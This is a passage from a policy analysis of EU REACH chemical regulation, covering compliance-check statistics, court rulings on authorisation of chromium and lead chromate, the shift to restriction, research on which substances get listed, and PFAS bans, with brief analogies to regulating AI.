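Most companies eventually supply the requested data. In slides on its first decade of checks, ECHA counted 1,442 completed evaluations, of which 1,235 (86%) ended with compliant information. The new data led ECHA to flag 73 substances for hazard classification. The compliance rate was lower in 2024, when ECHA finished its follow-up on 241 substances. Companies had sent the requested information in about 70% of these cases, and ECHA passed the other 30% to member states for enforcement, according to National Law Review's *ECHA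 Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). CIRS Group gives the same figures for 2025, but ECHA's annual report lists only 180 follow-ups on compliance checks for that year, so the 2024 figures are safer to quote.

ECHA cannot fine companies because Article 126 leaves penalties to the member states, and the penalties differ from country to country. ECHA invalidated or revoked 206 registrations in 2025, but it connects this work with companies that no longer exist, companies that have stopped making or importing a substance, and EU sanctions. The Commission's ideas for revising REACH included a power to revoke registrations over inadequate data.

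### Esso Raffinage: who decides whether a company has complied

ECHA's review of new data raises a legal question when a company sends something other than the required study. After a compliance check, ECHA ordered the French refiner Esso Raffinage in November 2012 to supply information including a study of harm to unborn young in a second animal species. The company sent arguments that it considered an adequate substitute. In April 2015 ECHA wrote to the French environment ministry that the dossier did not comply, and left the matter to France.

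Esso challenged the letter, and the EU's General Court annulled it in May 2018. Germany appealed because it thought the judgment took a decision away from national authorities. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in January 2021 in *Germany v Esso Raffinage* (C‑471/18 P). ECHA alone judges whether the information meets the requirements, including any substitute for the study it ordered. If it finds the information inadequate, it must adopt a formal decision, with the same rounds of comment and consultation as the original order. Member states enforce that decision.

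The ruling protects companies from informal letters they could not answer, and it prevents 27 national authorities from reaching different views of the same study. It also lengthens the process, because a company that sends a weak argument is entitled to another round before anyone can penalise it, and it keeps selling in the meantime. If a company sends nothing, it can expect ECHA to notify the national authorities directly, as ECHA did "without delay" in every such case in 2025.

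### From 5% to 20%

REACH, adopted in 2006, required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. ECHA met this quota for the 2010 deadline in the bands above 100 tonnes. It examined some randomly chosen dossiers in full, selected others because they raised several concerns, and searched the whole database for problems with particular types of test. These checks covered all or part of the data on about a third of the substances from that round.

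A 5% quota is a weak deterrent. If ECHA had chosen dossiers only at random, a company would have had a one in twenty chance of being checked. The usual consequence was an order to run the test it had skipped, so unless a national authority added a penalty, the company paid roughly what it would have paid at the start, only later.

In June 2019 ECHA (2019) announced that the minimum share of dossiers it must check would rise to 20% in each tonnage band, as part of a plan with the European Commission to deal with poor compliance. ECHA expected the new quota to cover about 30% of all registered substances. The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) adds that the two bodies would scrutinise all registrations by 2027. Most of this scrutiny is screening. According to the European Commission (2019), ECHA goes directly to risk management where it already knows enough, and opens a compliance check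 where it needs more information. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (European Commission, 2020) made the higher quota law in April 2020. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach it for dossiers of 100 tonnes and above, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest.

ECHA reported that it had met its target by the end of 2023, with 21% of full registrations checked (Textination's *ECHA*, 2024, a trade-press version of the announcement). But one check usually counts for several dossiers, because companies that register together rely on the same studies. In 2025, 190 full checks covered more than 1,170 dossiers but only 179 substances. A check on a chemical with 200 registrants therefore adds 200 times as much to the percentage as a check on a chemical with one. Nothing suggests that ECHA chooses cases to raise the percentage, but the 23.5% figure overstates how much of the data anyone has examined.

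The number of substances would be a better measure, but the published counts conflict. National Law Review gives 3,200 substances up to 2024, while CIRS Group gives 2,380 up to 2025. A running total cannot fall, so either the counting method changed or one figure is wrong. The counts equal about 15% and 11% of the 21,551 substances registered by 2018, well short of the 30% that ECHA expected in 2019. CIRS Group reports much higher coverage, 34.5%, for substances above 100 tonnes.

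### What the checks found

ECHA publishes results every February, as Article 54 requires. The table takes its yearly figures from Food Packaging Forum for 2016 and 2018, CIRS Group's *2020 Compliance Check Results*, Textination for 2023, National Law Review for 2024, and ECHA's annual report and CIRS Group for 2025.

| Year | Compliance checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 184 | Important information missing in 168 (91%) |
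| 2018 | 286 | More information requested in 211 (74%) |
| 2020 | 271 | Draft decisions requesting data in 240 (about 88%) |
| 2023 | 301 | 251 decisions |
| 2024 | 313 | 208 decisions |
| 2025 | 190 full, 24 targeted | 208 decisions |

The last three rows have no percentages because a decision often comes a year or more after the check began. ECHA's output fell in 2025, when it completed 190 full checks against an estimate of 200. It blamed staffing changes and computer problems. Great Britain, which has run its own copy of REACH since leaving the EU, does far fewer checks. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*, from the British regulator HSE, lists 13 completed checks, six of which led to draft decisions.

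ECHA looks for dossiers that probably have gaps, so the table does not show that about 80% or 90% of all dossiers break the law, though campaigners and journalists could easily read it that way. Suppose 300 of 1,000 dossiers are deficient, and ECHA's screening picks 200, of which 180 are deficient. ECHA would report a failure rate of 90% when the true rate was 30%. It could report the same 90% if 800 of the 1,000 were deficient. The reported rate mainly measures how well ECHA picks out deficient dossiers. In 2025 it inspected 13 dossiers from companies that had left a joint registration to submit their own data, and found nearly all of them non-compliant. That is a good reason to keep checking such companies, but it is not evidence about other companies.

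### The German review

Estimating a general rate requires a random sample or a review of every dossier. The nearest thing to a general rate comes from a review by BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, for the German Environment Agency. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,814 dossiers on existing substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, all from before April 2014. It covered eight types of data, four on health (such as mutations and harm to unborn young) and four on the environment (such as how fast the substance breaks down).

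The reviewers classed an item as non-compliant if the dossier contained neither a suitable study nor an adequate justification for omitting one. Common faults were read-across without proper documentation, studies that followed no recognised test guideline, and tests on a material that did not match the registered substance. In a separate sample, the test material did not match in 28% of the main studies. Depending on the type of data, 12% to 61% of items were non-compliant, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion on another 12% to 61%. BfR reported that, on average, about a third passed, a third lacked important data and a third remained undecided.

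Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, then screened 2,053 dossiers from the 100 to 1,000 tonne band and examined a random sample of 500 more closely. On average, 45% of items passed, 24% failed and 31% remained undecided. Data on harm to aquatic life failed most often, at 46%, so at least 46% of these dossiers had at least one gap. For reproductive harm, only 9% failed, but the reviewers could not decide on 76%. Standard tests on the registered substance accounted for about 12% of items. In 57%, the company relied on a substitute or gave a reason for not testing.

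On these figures, between 24% and 55% of the items in the middle band were non-compliant, depending on whether all or none of the undecided items were acceptable. In the top band the share was between about a third and two thirds. Even these ranges are uncertain, because the reviewers mostly checked whether a justification met the formal rules, not whether the science was sound. Some items that passed would probably fail a stricter test, and in other cases a company may have had a good reason but documented it badly. BfR warned against concluding that all the dossiers were incomplete, since REACH requires companies to avoid unnecessary animal tests. Both reviews also differ from ECHA's legal check, and the dossiers were from 2014 and 2017.

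Even so, the German figures are the best evidence of how registration worked without close supervision. Companies knew exactly which data they had to submit, but at least a quarter to a third of the items in the higher tonnage bands did not meet the requirements.

### The fourth report

The pace of checking rose after the quota changed. From 2021 to 2025 ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers, compared with about 6,000 in the previous twelve years. It issued 1,198 decisions with 6,693 requests for information, an average of between five and six per decision. It also finished screening all the high-tonnage dossiers. Screening can identify substances that may need regulation without any new tests. Of 119 substances newly registered above 100 tonnes in 2024, ECHA judged that 18 might need a restriction or an EU-wide hazard classification.

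In its announcement of the report, reproduced by Certifico (2026), ECHA still named data quality and the lack of timely updates among the main problems. In 2019, the Commission had promised rules on deadlines for updates. According to CIRS Group, ECHA also reported a backlog in follow-up work and a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms (very fine particles of a substance), for which most registrants had not met their obligations. More checks had led to more requests, but ECHA still could not assume that a new dossier was complete.

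ECHA also rarely checks a study at the laboratory that ran it. In 2025 it requested 12 study audits, 11 of which it chose at random. For nearly all other studies, it relies on the account the company submits.

### Unregistered imports

Compliance checks cover only registered substances. National inspectors look for unregistered ones, and they coordinate their work through ECHA's Forum, a network of enforcement authorities. In 2024, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 controls on imports, mostly of goods from China (ECHA, *Forum REF-12 project report*, 2025).

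Inspectors checked registration for 1,211 substances, of which 803 needed one. Importers had broken the rules for 146 of these (18%), nearly always because no registration existed. The rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for substances in mixtures, such as cleaning products. The Forum thinks the likely reason is that companies outside the EU do not know the rules. An importer of a mixture also has to add up the yearly tonnage of each ingredient and, like the importers in the S.P.C.M. case, depends on foreign suppliers for the recipe.

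The 32% does not apply to all imported mixtures. Each country chose its own targets, often with customs data that pointed to likely offenders, and Belgium reported 428 controls and Estonia nine. ECHA warns that the project "was not designed as a study of the EU-EEA market". Inspectors found 38 of 80 substances from Türkiye in breach and four of 61 from the United States, but this difference could reflect how they picked the shipments. An earlier Forum project found registrations missing for only 6.5% of substances, but it also covered manufacturers inside the EU.

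A 2026 document from the Council of the EU nevertheless cites the project to support its claim that a "significant compliance gap" remains, especially for imports. The claim is reasonable because the inspectors found many breaches, but nobody has measured the gap across the whole market. In 80% of the registration checks, inspectors worked from customs records of past imports, so the goods had already entered the EU. For these importers, the "no data, no market" rule was enforced after the sale, if at all.

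## Authorisation, 2008 to 2026: who must prove that a hazardous use may continue

A company can keep selling its chemical during a compliance check. For the most hazardous substances, lawmakers reversed that default and made the applicant justify the use. But the authorities must first justify putting a substance on the Authorisation List, and an applicant who files in time can keep using it for years.

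Articles 55 to 64 of REACH set out the authorisation procedure. Its stated aims are to properly control the risks of substances of very high concern (SVHCs) and to gradually replace these substances with economically and technically viable alternatives.

### Getting onto the Candidate List

Article 57 lists six grounds for calling a substance an SVHC. The first two, as printed in *Substances to be included in Annex XIV* (2020), cover chemicals that meet the EU criteria for causing cancer or inherited mutations in category 1A or 1B. Category 1A means that the effect in people is known, and 1B that scientists presume it, mostly from animal studies. The third covers reproductive harm in the same two categories. Chemicals in category 2, where scientists only suspect the effect, do not qualify on these grounds. The fourth and fifth cover chemicals that persist and build up in living things. Toxic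 chemicals qualify if they meet the ordinary criteria for persistence and accumulation, while those that are very persistent and accumulate very strongly qualify without evidence of toxicity.

The sixth ground, Article 57(f), covers substances that fit none of the others but for which there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that raise an equivalent level of concern. The authorities judge this case by case, and the law gives hormone disruptors as an example. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) records that ECHA listed n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves after repeated exposure, on this ground in February 2026. The clause allows the list to cover hazards that the drafters did not specify, but each one has to be argued over.

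A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can propose a substance by submitting a dossier on its hazards. Anyone can then comment for 45 days. If nobody objects, ECHA adds the substance to the list. Otherwise a committee of national representatives must agree unanimously, and if it can't, the Commission decides. For a carcinogen, the dossier has to establish only the hazard, so a company cannot keep the substance off the list by showing that workers are rarely exposed to it.

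Listing a substance starts some duties at once but does not stop anyone from making or using it. According to AIHA's *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026), suppliers must update the safety data sheets they give to customers. A firm that sells an object containing more than 0.1% of the substance by weight must tell its business customers, and must answer consumers who ask. Makers and importers of such objects must also notify ECHA if the substance in them totals more than one tonne a year, with some exceptions.

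ECHA published the first Candidate List in October 2008 with 15 substances. By 4 February 2026 it had 253 entries, according to EMSNow's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026), a reprint of ECHA's announcement. Some entries cover groups of chemicals, so the number of individual chemicals is higher, but it is still far below the White Paper's estimate of 1,400 and the roughly 1,500 SVHCs that officials forecast in 2013.

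### From the Candidate List to the Authorisation List

ECHA recommends substances from the Candidate List for the Authorisation List, giving priority to those that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, widely used, or sold in high volumes. Tonnage therefore matters again at this stage. The Commission makes the final decision with the member states. In November 2025 ECHA recommended four substances, including melamine, according to CDX's *ECHA Recommends Four Substances for REACH Authorisation List* (2025). In 2026 it consulted on further candidates, including the ultraviolet absorber UV-326, according to the *207 REACH Newsletter* of the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKO).

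The Authorisation List is by far the shorter of the two. The first six substances went on it in February 2011, and additions in April 2022 brought it to 59 entries.

Under Article 58, each entry has a sunset date, when the ban begins, and a latest application date. *Inclusion of substances in Annex XIV* (2009) sets the latest application date at least 18 months before the sunset date. For chromium trioxide, which factories use to plate metal and plastic, the latest application date was 21 March 2016 and the sunset date was 21 September 2017.

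The ban does not apply to scientific research, to intermediates, or to the substance in imported finished objects. A European factory therefore needs permission to treat a part with a listed chemical, while a competitor abroad can use the same chemical and ship the finished part to the EU, unless a restriction prohibits it.

### Two ways to get permission

Article 60 provides two grounds for an authorisation. Under the first, the Commission must grant the authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled, which in practice means that exposure stays below a level at which no harm is expected.

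The first ground is not available for substances without a known safe level, or for persistent and accumulating substances, however well the applicant contains them. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) found, for example, that no safe level could be set for the cancer risk of chromium trioxide. Applicants for these substances must use the other ground, Article 60(4), and show that the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies. Even then, the Commission "may" grant permission but does not have to.

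An invented example shows which of the two conditions is harder to meet. Suppose a plating firm has 50 exposed workers, and 40 years of exposure would give each an extra 4 in 1,000 chance of lung cancer. Over a 12-year authorisation, the expected number of extra cancers is about 50 × 0.004 × 12/40, or 0.06. If analysts value a case at €5 million, the harm is €300,000. Closing the plating line might easily cost the firm and its workers several million euros. So most operating businesses would pass the first test, and much depends on the second, whether another coating would work.

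The applicant must submit a chemical safety report, an analysis of the alternatives and, if a suitable alternative exists, a plan for switching to it. RAC and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) have ten months to draft opinions, while ECHA invites outsiders to send information on alternatives. After the final opinions, the Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision, which the member states vote on. Every authorisation is time-limited, so the holder must argue the case again. The committees usually start from seven years, but recommend about four when the evidence is weak and twelve when substitution will clearly take a long time.

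| Situation | Who must show what | What companies may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for the Candidate List | The authority must show the hazard | Sell and use |
| On the Candidate List | ECHA must justify the priority for the next list | Sell and use, and inform customers |
| Application filed by the latest application date | The applicant must show control, or benefits and no alternative | Continue past the sunset date until the decision |
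| No application, or a late one | The same | Stop at the sunset date |
| Review of an authorisation, if the holder files in time | The holder must make the case again | Continue until the decision |

The third row matters most in practice. The 18 months between the two dates were supposed to give the authorities enough time to rule before the ban began, but applicants lost nothing if the ruling came later. Companies had similarly benefited from delay under the old law, although REACH at least requires them to file a complete case first.

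### How many applications, and what became of them

Chromium dominates the caseload. CDX's *ECHA Committees Advance Chromium VI and Octocrylene Dossiers* (2026) reports that RAC and SEAC adopted five opinions and agreed 11 draft opinions at their March 2026 meetings, and that all 11 drafts concerned chromium(VI), the toxic form of the metal found in chromium trioxide. BMLUK's *Update EU-Chemikalienrecht 2025 mit REACH Schwerpunkt* (2025), a set of slides from Austria's environment ministry, reports that the member states' committee had discussed and voted on more than 90 authorisation decisions since May 2024. BAFU's *EU-Zulassungen, auf die sich Schweizer Akteure berufen können* (2026), the Swiss environment office's list of EU authorisations that Swiss companies can also rely on, ran to 63 pages in January 2026.

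Some applications succeed only in part. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) granted Doureca, a Portuguese firm, permission to use chromium trioxide in plating plastic car parts. On the same day it only partly granted a request by OsmaPlast, a Romanian firm, to plate parts for coffee machines and bathrooms. In April it also gave a French electroplating company a partial authorisation. CDX, a compliance information service, reports that applications for lead chromate compounds and some uses of chromium trioxide ended in refusal or annulment.

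Other applicants withdraw. A table of applications on Certifico's site, apparently the Commission's own, records a withdrawal by the chemical maker DEZA in March 2023. Withdrawal can be a good result if the company has found a substitute. But an applicant who withdraws after the sunset date has used the substance in the meantime without having to show that the use should be authorised.

### The lead chromate pigments

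Two court cases established what the burden of persuasion means in practice. The first concerned a yellow and a red pigment containing lead and chromium, valued for bright, durable paint on machinery, road markings and plastics. Both are on the Authorisation List because they are carcinogenic and can harm reproduction, with a sunset date in May 2015. In November 2013 the EU representative of a Canadian manufacturer, Dominion Colour Corporation, applied to keep supplying them for six uses.

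During the consultation, other companies said safer pigments were already available. The applicant replied that none of them matched the lead chromates in colour, opacity and resistance to heat and weather. SEAC accepted that there was no suitable alternative. Sweden disagreed, but in September 2016 the Commission granted the authorisation on the unusual condition that customers use the pigments only where the performance of lead chromate was necessary and report on the alternatives they had considered.

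Sweden sued, and the General Court annulled the decision in March 2019 (T‑837/16). The judges took the condition as evidence that the Commission had not established that there was no alternative for these uses, since otherwise it would have had no reason to ask the customers to check. The Court also held that the applicant must prove that there is no suitable alternative. If the evidence leaves that uncertain, the Commission must refuse the authorisation and cannot use conditions to make up for the missing proof.

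The Commission appealed and lost on the main point in February 2021 (C‑389/19 P), but the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's refusal to keep the authorisation in force while the Commission reconsidered. The General Court had refused because of the danger to health. However, the company had applied in time, so annulling the authorisation would have made its application pending again and allowed it to sell the pigments without any of the conditions. The Court of Justice considered this worse than keeping the flawed authorisation, so it left the authorisation in place until a new decision.

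Because of the judgment, the Commission now asks first whether a suitable alternative is generally available in the EU. If there is one but the applicant cannot yet use it, the applicant must submit a plan for switching.

### The chromium trioxide consortium

In the second, much larger case, the German company Lanxess and six others applied in May 2015 on behalf of a supply chain that included thousands of factories. Their application covered six broad categories of use, such as "functional chrome plating" and surface treatment for aerospace. REACH allows a supplier to apply for its customers, which spares small firms the expense but requires the applicant to describe conditions in workplaces it does not run.

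RAC found that the exposure measurements came from a small share of the sites covered, and that it could not tell how representative they were. SEAC could not rule out feasible alternatives for some of the many products in each category. The Parliament objected to the draft decision in March 2019. In December 2020, more than five years after the application and three after the sunset date, the Commission authorised most of the uses. It asked the companies for better exposure data, which it would examine at the next review.

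The Parliament took the Commission to the Court of Justice, which annulled most of the authorisation on 20 April 2023 (C‑144/21). The Court held that an authority cannot find that benefits outweigh a risk when it does not know the size of the risk, and that the review procedure is not meant to fix an application that was inadequate from the start. It let the authorisation stand for up to another year because ending it immediately would have had serious economic consequences.

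Both judgments give the burden of persuasion legal force, because doubt counts against the applicant. But the Court did not rule against the chromium authorisation until five and a half years after the sunset date, and plating continued throughout. A regulator that asked an AI developer for a safety case before release could face the same obstacle, because the uses of a general-purpose model are broader than "functional chrome plating" and its developer knows even less about each customer's premises.

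### Moving chromium to restriction

After the judgment, companies could no longer count on one application for a whole industry. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction, the procedure in which the authorities must show a risk. According to *European Commission (EC) Advanced Restriction of Chromium(VI) Substances under REACH Regulation*, a summary by the consultancy Freyr, the Commission did so because unexpectedly many applications had overwhelmed ECHA's committees and delayed decisions, and it thought the delays were harming health protection and slowing substitution.

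ECHA concluded that a restriction was the most appropriate EU-wide measure for chromium(VI), according to ChemLinked's *ECHA's Conclusion Justifies Restriction on Chromium (VI) under REACH*. The Commission plans to move the chromium(VI) substances from the Authorisation List to the list of restricted substances in a single legal act, so that there is no gap between the two regimes, according to EcoMundo's *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH*. Until then, the authorisation system applies. Early in 2026, WKO's *206 REACH Newsletter* reported that 88 chromium(VI) authorisations would be extended while the restriction was prepared.

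SEAC has agreed a draft opinion on restricting thirteen chromium(VI) compounds. The consultation on it ran from 17 June to 17 August 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026). The final opinion was due in November, after which the Commission and the member states have to decide on the restriction.

Eurospace (2026), the association of Europe's space manufacturers, supports replacing authorisation with something more predictable, but calls the strictest restriction options, including the one RAC prefers, clearly disproportionate. It would rather leave exposure limits to workplace safety law. It also notes that SEAC has not fully assessed the effects along the supply chain. That argument helps industry more under restriction than under authorisation, because missing information counts against a plating firm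 that applies for authorisation but weakens the authorities' proposal for a restriction.

One rule with an enforceable exposure limit may protect more workers than hundreds of case files that officials take years to read, so the switch isn't necessarily a retreat. The switch does suggest that individual permission works only while the number of applicants stays small. The Commission required a separate judgement on each use of a widely used industrial chemical, and the committees couldn't keep up with the applications.

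### Which substances get listed

The authorities can shift the burden of proof to companies only for the substances they choose to list. Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2022), in *Economic interests cloud hazard reductions in the European regulation*, tested what drives that choice. They compared the 303 individual substances on the Candidate List in February 2020 with all 22,425 registered substances and with two expert lists that have no legal force. These were the campaign group ChemSec's SIN ("Substitute It Now") list, with 999 chemicals, and the Swedish Chemicals Agency's PRIO list, with 1,938.

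For each substance they measured five things. The health score was the share of companies that labelled it as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, with the more severe "danger" labels counting double. An environmental score did the same for harm to aquatic life. The other three were the tonnage band, the number of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA) with a current or past registrant, and a rank from 0 to 4 for how often the substance appeared in 36 toxicology journals between 2000 and 2019. They scaled every variable to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a logistic regression, which in outline is

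ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·health + b₂·environment + b₃·tonnage + b₄·countries + b₅·publications

where p is the probability that a substance is on the Candidate List.

Toxicity raised the odds of listing. In the comparison with all registered substances, moving the health score from its lowest to its highest value multiplied the odds by 184. A very well-studied chemical had 46 times the odds of one with no publications. The largest effect was negative and came from the number of EEA countries that made or imported a substance. If all of them did, its odds were 520 times lower than if none did. Of the 303 listed substances, 144 had no production or import in the EEA. The pattern was stronger for the Authorisation List, where 36 of 86 substances had no registrants.

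On the log-odds scale that the model uses, the country and toxicity effects are fairly close, at about 6.3 and 5.2. Coria and colleagues describe the country effect as almost three times as large because they compare 520 with 184. The first few countries also account for much of the country effect, because the researchers took the square root of the number of countries. If the scale runs up to 30 countries, going from none to one already cuts the odds by about two thirds. The finding therefore mostly reflects whether anyone in Europe sells the substance at all, and less how many countries do.

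They offer two explanations. Member states may propose "low-hanging" fruit, hazardous chemicals whose listing will cost nobody in Europe any money. Or they may want to keep such chemicals from entering the market as replacements for ones already listed. Many of the proposals for unsold substances came from Germany and Sweden, which have long pushed for stricter rules, and this fits the second explanation better. In their summary, the researchers lean towards the first.

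### The dispute over the study

In 2025, Mörk and colleagues published an objection in the same journal, *Proactive measures help shape the EU candidate list of substances of very high concern*, which credits the authorities with foresight. They argued that the study confused correlation with causation and used poor stand-ins for the factors it was meant to measure. The authorities often list related chemicals as a group, which can fill the list with members nobody sells, and the study's tonnages dated from 2020 rather than the year of listing. Mörk and colleagues also attributed the result to a strong negative correlation between being on the Candidate List and being registered.

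Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2025) reran the comparison in *Reply to “Proactive measures help shape the EU candidate list”*. They kept only the substance with the most countries from each group and used the tonnage band from the year of listing. Neither change had a significant effect on the results, nor did dropping tonnage altogether or counting registrants instead of countries. They noted that the 2022 article had stated that its model could not establish causes, and that the objectors had collected data only on listed substances and so had nothing to compare them with.

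The reply deals well with the points about grouping and timing, but not with the point about registration. A substance enters the comparison group because a company registered it, so it will nearly always have at least one producing country recorded. A substance can be on the Candidate List without being registered. The model's result that listed substances are far more likely to have no producing country is therefore partly due to how the two groups were put together. Counting registrants instead of countries doesn't solve this problem.

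The comparisons with the SIN and PRIO lists are fairer, because those lists also include chemicals that nobody has registered, but they give mixed results. Once the model allows for the other factors, Candidate List substances have lower tonnages than SIN substances but come from more countries. They have higher tonnages than PRIO substances, and the number of countries makes no significant difference. So the claim that missing production predicts listing better than toxicity depends heavily on the comparison group.

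In early 2020, 144 of the 303 listed substances had no registered producer or importer in Europe, a count that depends on no model and that both sides can accept. Listing those substances could not have removed much from the market at that date. The data can't distinguish between authorities avoiding a fight and authorities preventing a future problem, because both motives would produce the same pattern. Some companies may also have dropped a chemical before the 2010 registration deadline because they expected it to be listed, which would produce that pattern too. Separating these explanations would require the history of each proposal, including the ones that officials considered but never made.

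In their reply, Coria and colleagues partly accept the objection. They now say the Candidate List appears to be a list of potential "regrettable substitutes", chemicals that could replace a banned one and be just as harmful, and ask why REACH has turned to these while known hazards stay in use. An AI regulator that had to name dangerous capabilities one at a time would also be drawn to those that no company is selling, since they are easier to designate.

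### Did companies replace the substances?

The procedure is meant to encourage substitution, but the evidence that it does is mostly indirect. Eurospace says that chromium(VI) use has already fallen significantly under the authorisation system, but it gives no figures, and the claim supports its case for milder limits. By contrast, the Commission complained that delayed decisions were holding back substitution.

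Coria and colleagues report in their reply that the tonnage bands of the listed substances varied little between 2008 and 2020 compared with the data they had used before. Listing may have had little effect on use, but the bands could also have stayed the same despite a lot of substitution, because each spans a tenfold range. A chemical whose sales fell from 900 tonnes a year to 150 would still be in the band from 100 to 1,000. Nor would a fall in tonnage prove that listing had caused it, since firms also drop chemicals because of costs, workplace limits or customers' own blacklists.

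A fall in tonnage also does not show what replaced the chemical. In February 2026 ECHA added bisphenol AF to the Candidate List, which has included its close chemical relative bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient, since 2017. A company that had switched from bisphenol A to bisphenol AF would have counted as a success in any statistic on bisphenol A. The best argument for the proactive approach that Mörk and colleagues defend is that regulators can list related chemicals before companies adopt them.

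Substitution can be slow even for uses that are hardly essential when the procedure gives an applicant time. The Commission ruled on the Romanian firm's coffee machine and bathroom parts more than eight years after the sunset date for chromium trioxide.

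## Restriction, 2009 to 2026: single substances, groups and PFAS

When the Commission decided to move chromium(VI) from authorisation to restriction, it shifted the burden of persuasion from industry back to the authorities. A restriction is the strongest measure in REACH because it can ban a substance for every company at once, without individual applications. But an authority has to make the case for it first, and companies can keep selling the substance in the meantime.

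### How the EU adopts a restriction

Articles 67 to 73 of REACH set out the restriction procedure and took effect on 1 June 2009, when Annex XVII absorbed the bans already adopted under the 1976 directive. Under Article 67, nobody may make, sell or use a listed substance except as its entry in the annex allows. An entry may ban the substance altogether, ban one use, or cap its concentration in a product. It can also cover imported finished objects, which authorisation does not.

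Under Article 68(1), a restriction requires an "unacceptable risk" to health or the environment that calls for action across the EU. The decision must take account of the social and economic effects, including the availability of alternatives. REACH does not define "unacceptable", so in practice the authorities argue each case on its evidence.

A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares the dossier. A member state must first announce its intention, and then has 12 months to submit. Its dossier must describe the hazard and the exposure, explain why existing rules are not enough, and justify EU-wide action. ECHA publishes the dossier and takes comments for six months. ECHA's risk committee, RAC, has nine months from publication to say whether the restriction would reduce the risk. Its socio-economic committee, SEAC, has 12 months to weigh the costs and benefits, and must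 open its draft opinion to comment for 60 days.

The Commission then has three months to draft an amendment to Annex XVII. The opinions are not binding, but the Commission must explain any departure from them in detail. Member states vote on the draft in a committee, and the Parliament and the Council have three months to block it. If everyone kept to the time limits, a restriction would take about two and a half years from the first announcement.

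The burden of persuasion also has legal force in restriction, where it falls on the Commission. In November 2013 the General Court annulled part of a 2011 restriction on cadmium in plastics (T‑456/11) because the Commission had extended the ban to certain pigments without properly assessing the risk from them. In the lead chromate case, where the burden fell on the applicant, the same court held that doubt about alternatives should have led to a refusal of permission.

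### Two shortcuts

Article 68(2) offers a faster way to restrict substances that consumers could use and that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm in category 1A or 1B. The Commission can propose a restriction without a dossier or opinions from RAC and SEAC, although member states still vote. Hazard alone is enough to start the procedure. The reasoning is that nobody can control how a family uses a product at home, whereas an employer can require gloves and ventilation. The Commission used this route in 2018 to limit 33 substances in clothing and shoes.

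This route depends on good hazard classifications. A company that sells a few tonnes of an old chemical may never have tested it for cancer or reproductive harm, and without that evidence nobody can place the chemical in category 1A or 1B. The least understood chemicals therefore have to go through the slow procedure, where the lack of data weakens the authority's case.

Article 129 lets a member state impose a provisional measure on its own territory, even against a substance that complies with REACH, if it has good grounds to believe urgent action is essential. It must send its evidence to the Commission, which has 60 days to approve the measure for a limited period or order the country to withdraw it. If the Commission approves a national restriction, the country has three months to submit a dossier for an EU-wide one. In 2013 France used Article 129 against ammonium salts that can release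 ammonia into homes from cellulose insulation, and an EU-wide restriction followed in 2016.

Normally a product stays on the market until the EU decides to restrict it, but Article 129 lets a country take it off its national market first. The country must be ready to defend a full dossier soon afterwards.

### The number of restrictions

Entries 1 to 58 of Annex XVII came from the older law. Between 2010 and 2024 the Commission added entries 59 to 79, about one and a half a year, and amended some older entries. According to its July 2026 restrictions roadmap, it has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, about two and a half a year. The rates are not strictly comparable if the later count includes amendments, but neither is fast for a market of more than 20,000 registered substances.

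In its first roadmap, published in 2022, the Commission promised to tackle whole families of chemicals, including flame retardants, bisphenols, PVC and its additives, and PFAS, and said progress would be "transparent and timely". A review by ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, found nearly two thirds of the roadmap's 22 files "effectively frozen", according to EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice*. Both organisations campaign for faster bans and chose what counted as frozen. Their finding can still be consistent with the Commission's count, because restrictions already well advanced in 2022 could be adopted while newer files stalled.

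Some of the delay comes after the scientists have finished. EcoPolitic's *European Commission was criticized for its slowness in withdrawing dangerous substances* reports that an inquiry by Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, found that the Commission took more than 14 months on average to decide on dangerous chemicals. She also criticised the secrecy of the committee where member states vote, whose public records gave little information about the reasons for delays or individual governments' positions. Her inquiry dealt mainly with authorisation, but the same committee votes on restrictions.

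### PFAS, one at a time

PFAS are synthetic chemicals whose carbon–fluorine bonds hardly break down in nature. They repel water, grease and dirt and withstand heat, so manufacturers have used them in rainwear, pans, firefighting foam and the equipment that makes computer chips. Industrial production began in the 1940s. About 10,000 PFAS exist and more than 1,400 are in production and use, according to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's auditor. Studies over the past decade have linked exposure to cancer, reduced fertility and a weaker antibody response to some vaccines.

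For almost twenty years the EU dealt with PFAS singly or in small groups. RFI's *Forever chemicals could cost Europe* (2026) describes most of these measures. Some of the bans fall under a separate EU law on persistent organic pollutants (POPs), which implements the Stockholm Convention, an international treaty.

| Year | What the EU restricted | Under which law |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | PFOS, used in firefighting foam and stain-proofing | The 1976 directive, later the POPs law |
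| 2017 | PFOA, used in making non-stick coatings | REACH, then the POPs law from 2020 |
| 2021 | Related acids with 9 to 14 carbon atoms | REACH |
| 2023 | PFHxS, a shorter relative of PFOS | The POPs law |
| 2024 | PFHxA, a shorter relative of PFOA, in some consumer uses | REACH |
| 2025 | All PFAS in firefighting foam | REACH |
| 2026 | Related acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms | The POPs law |
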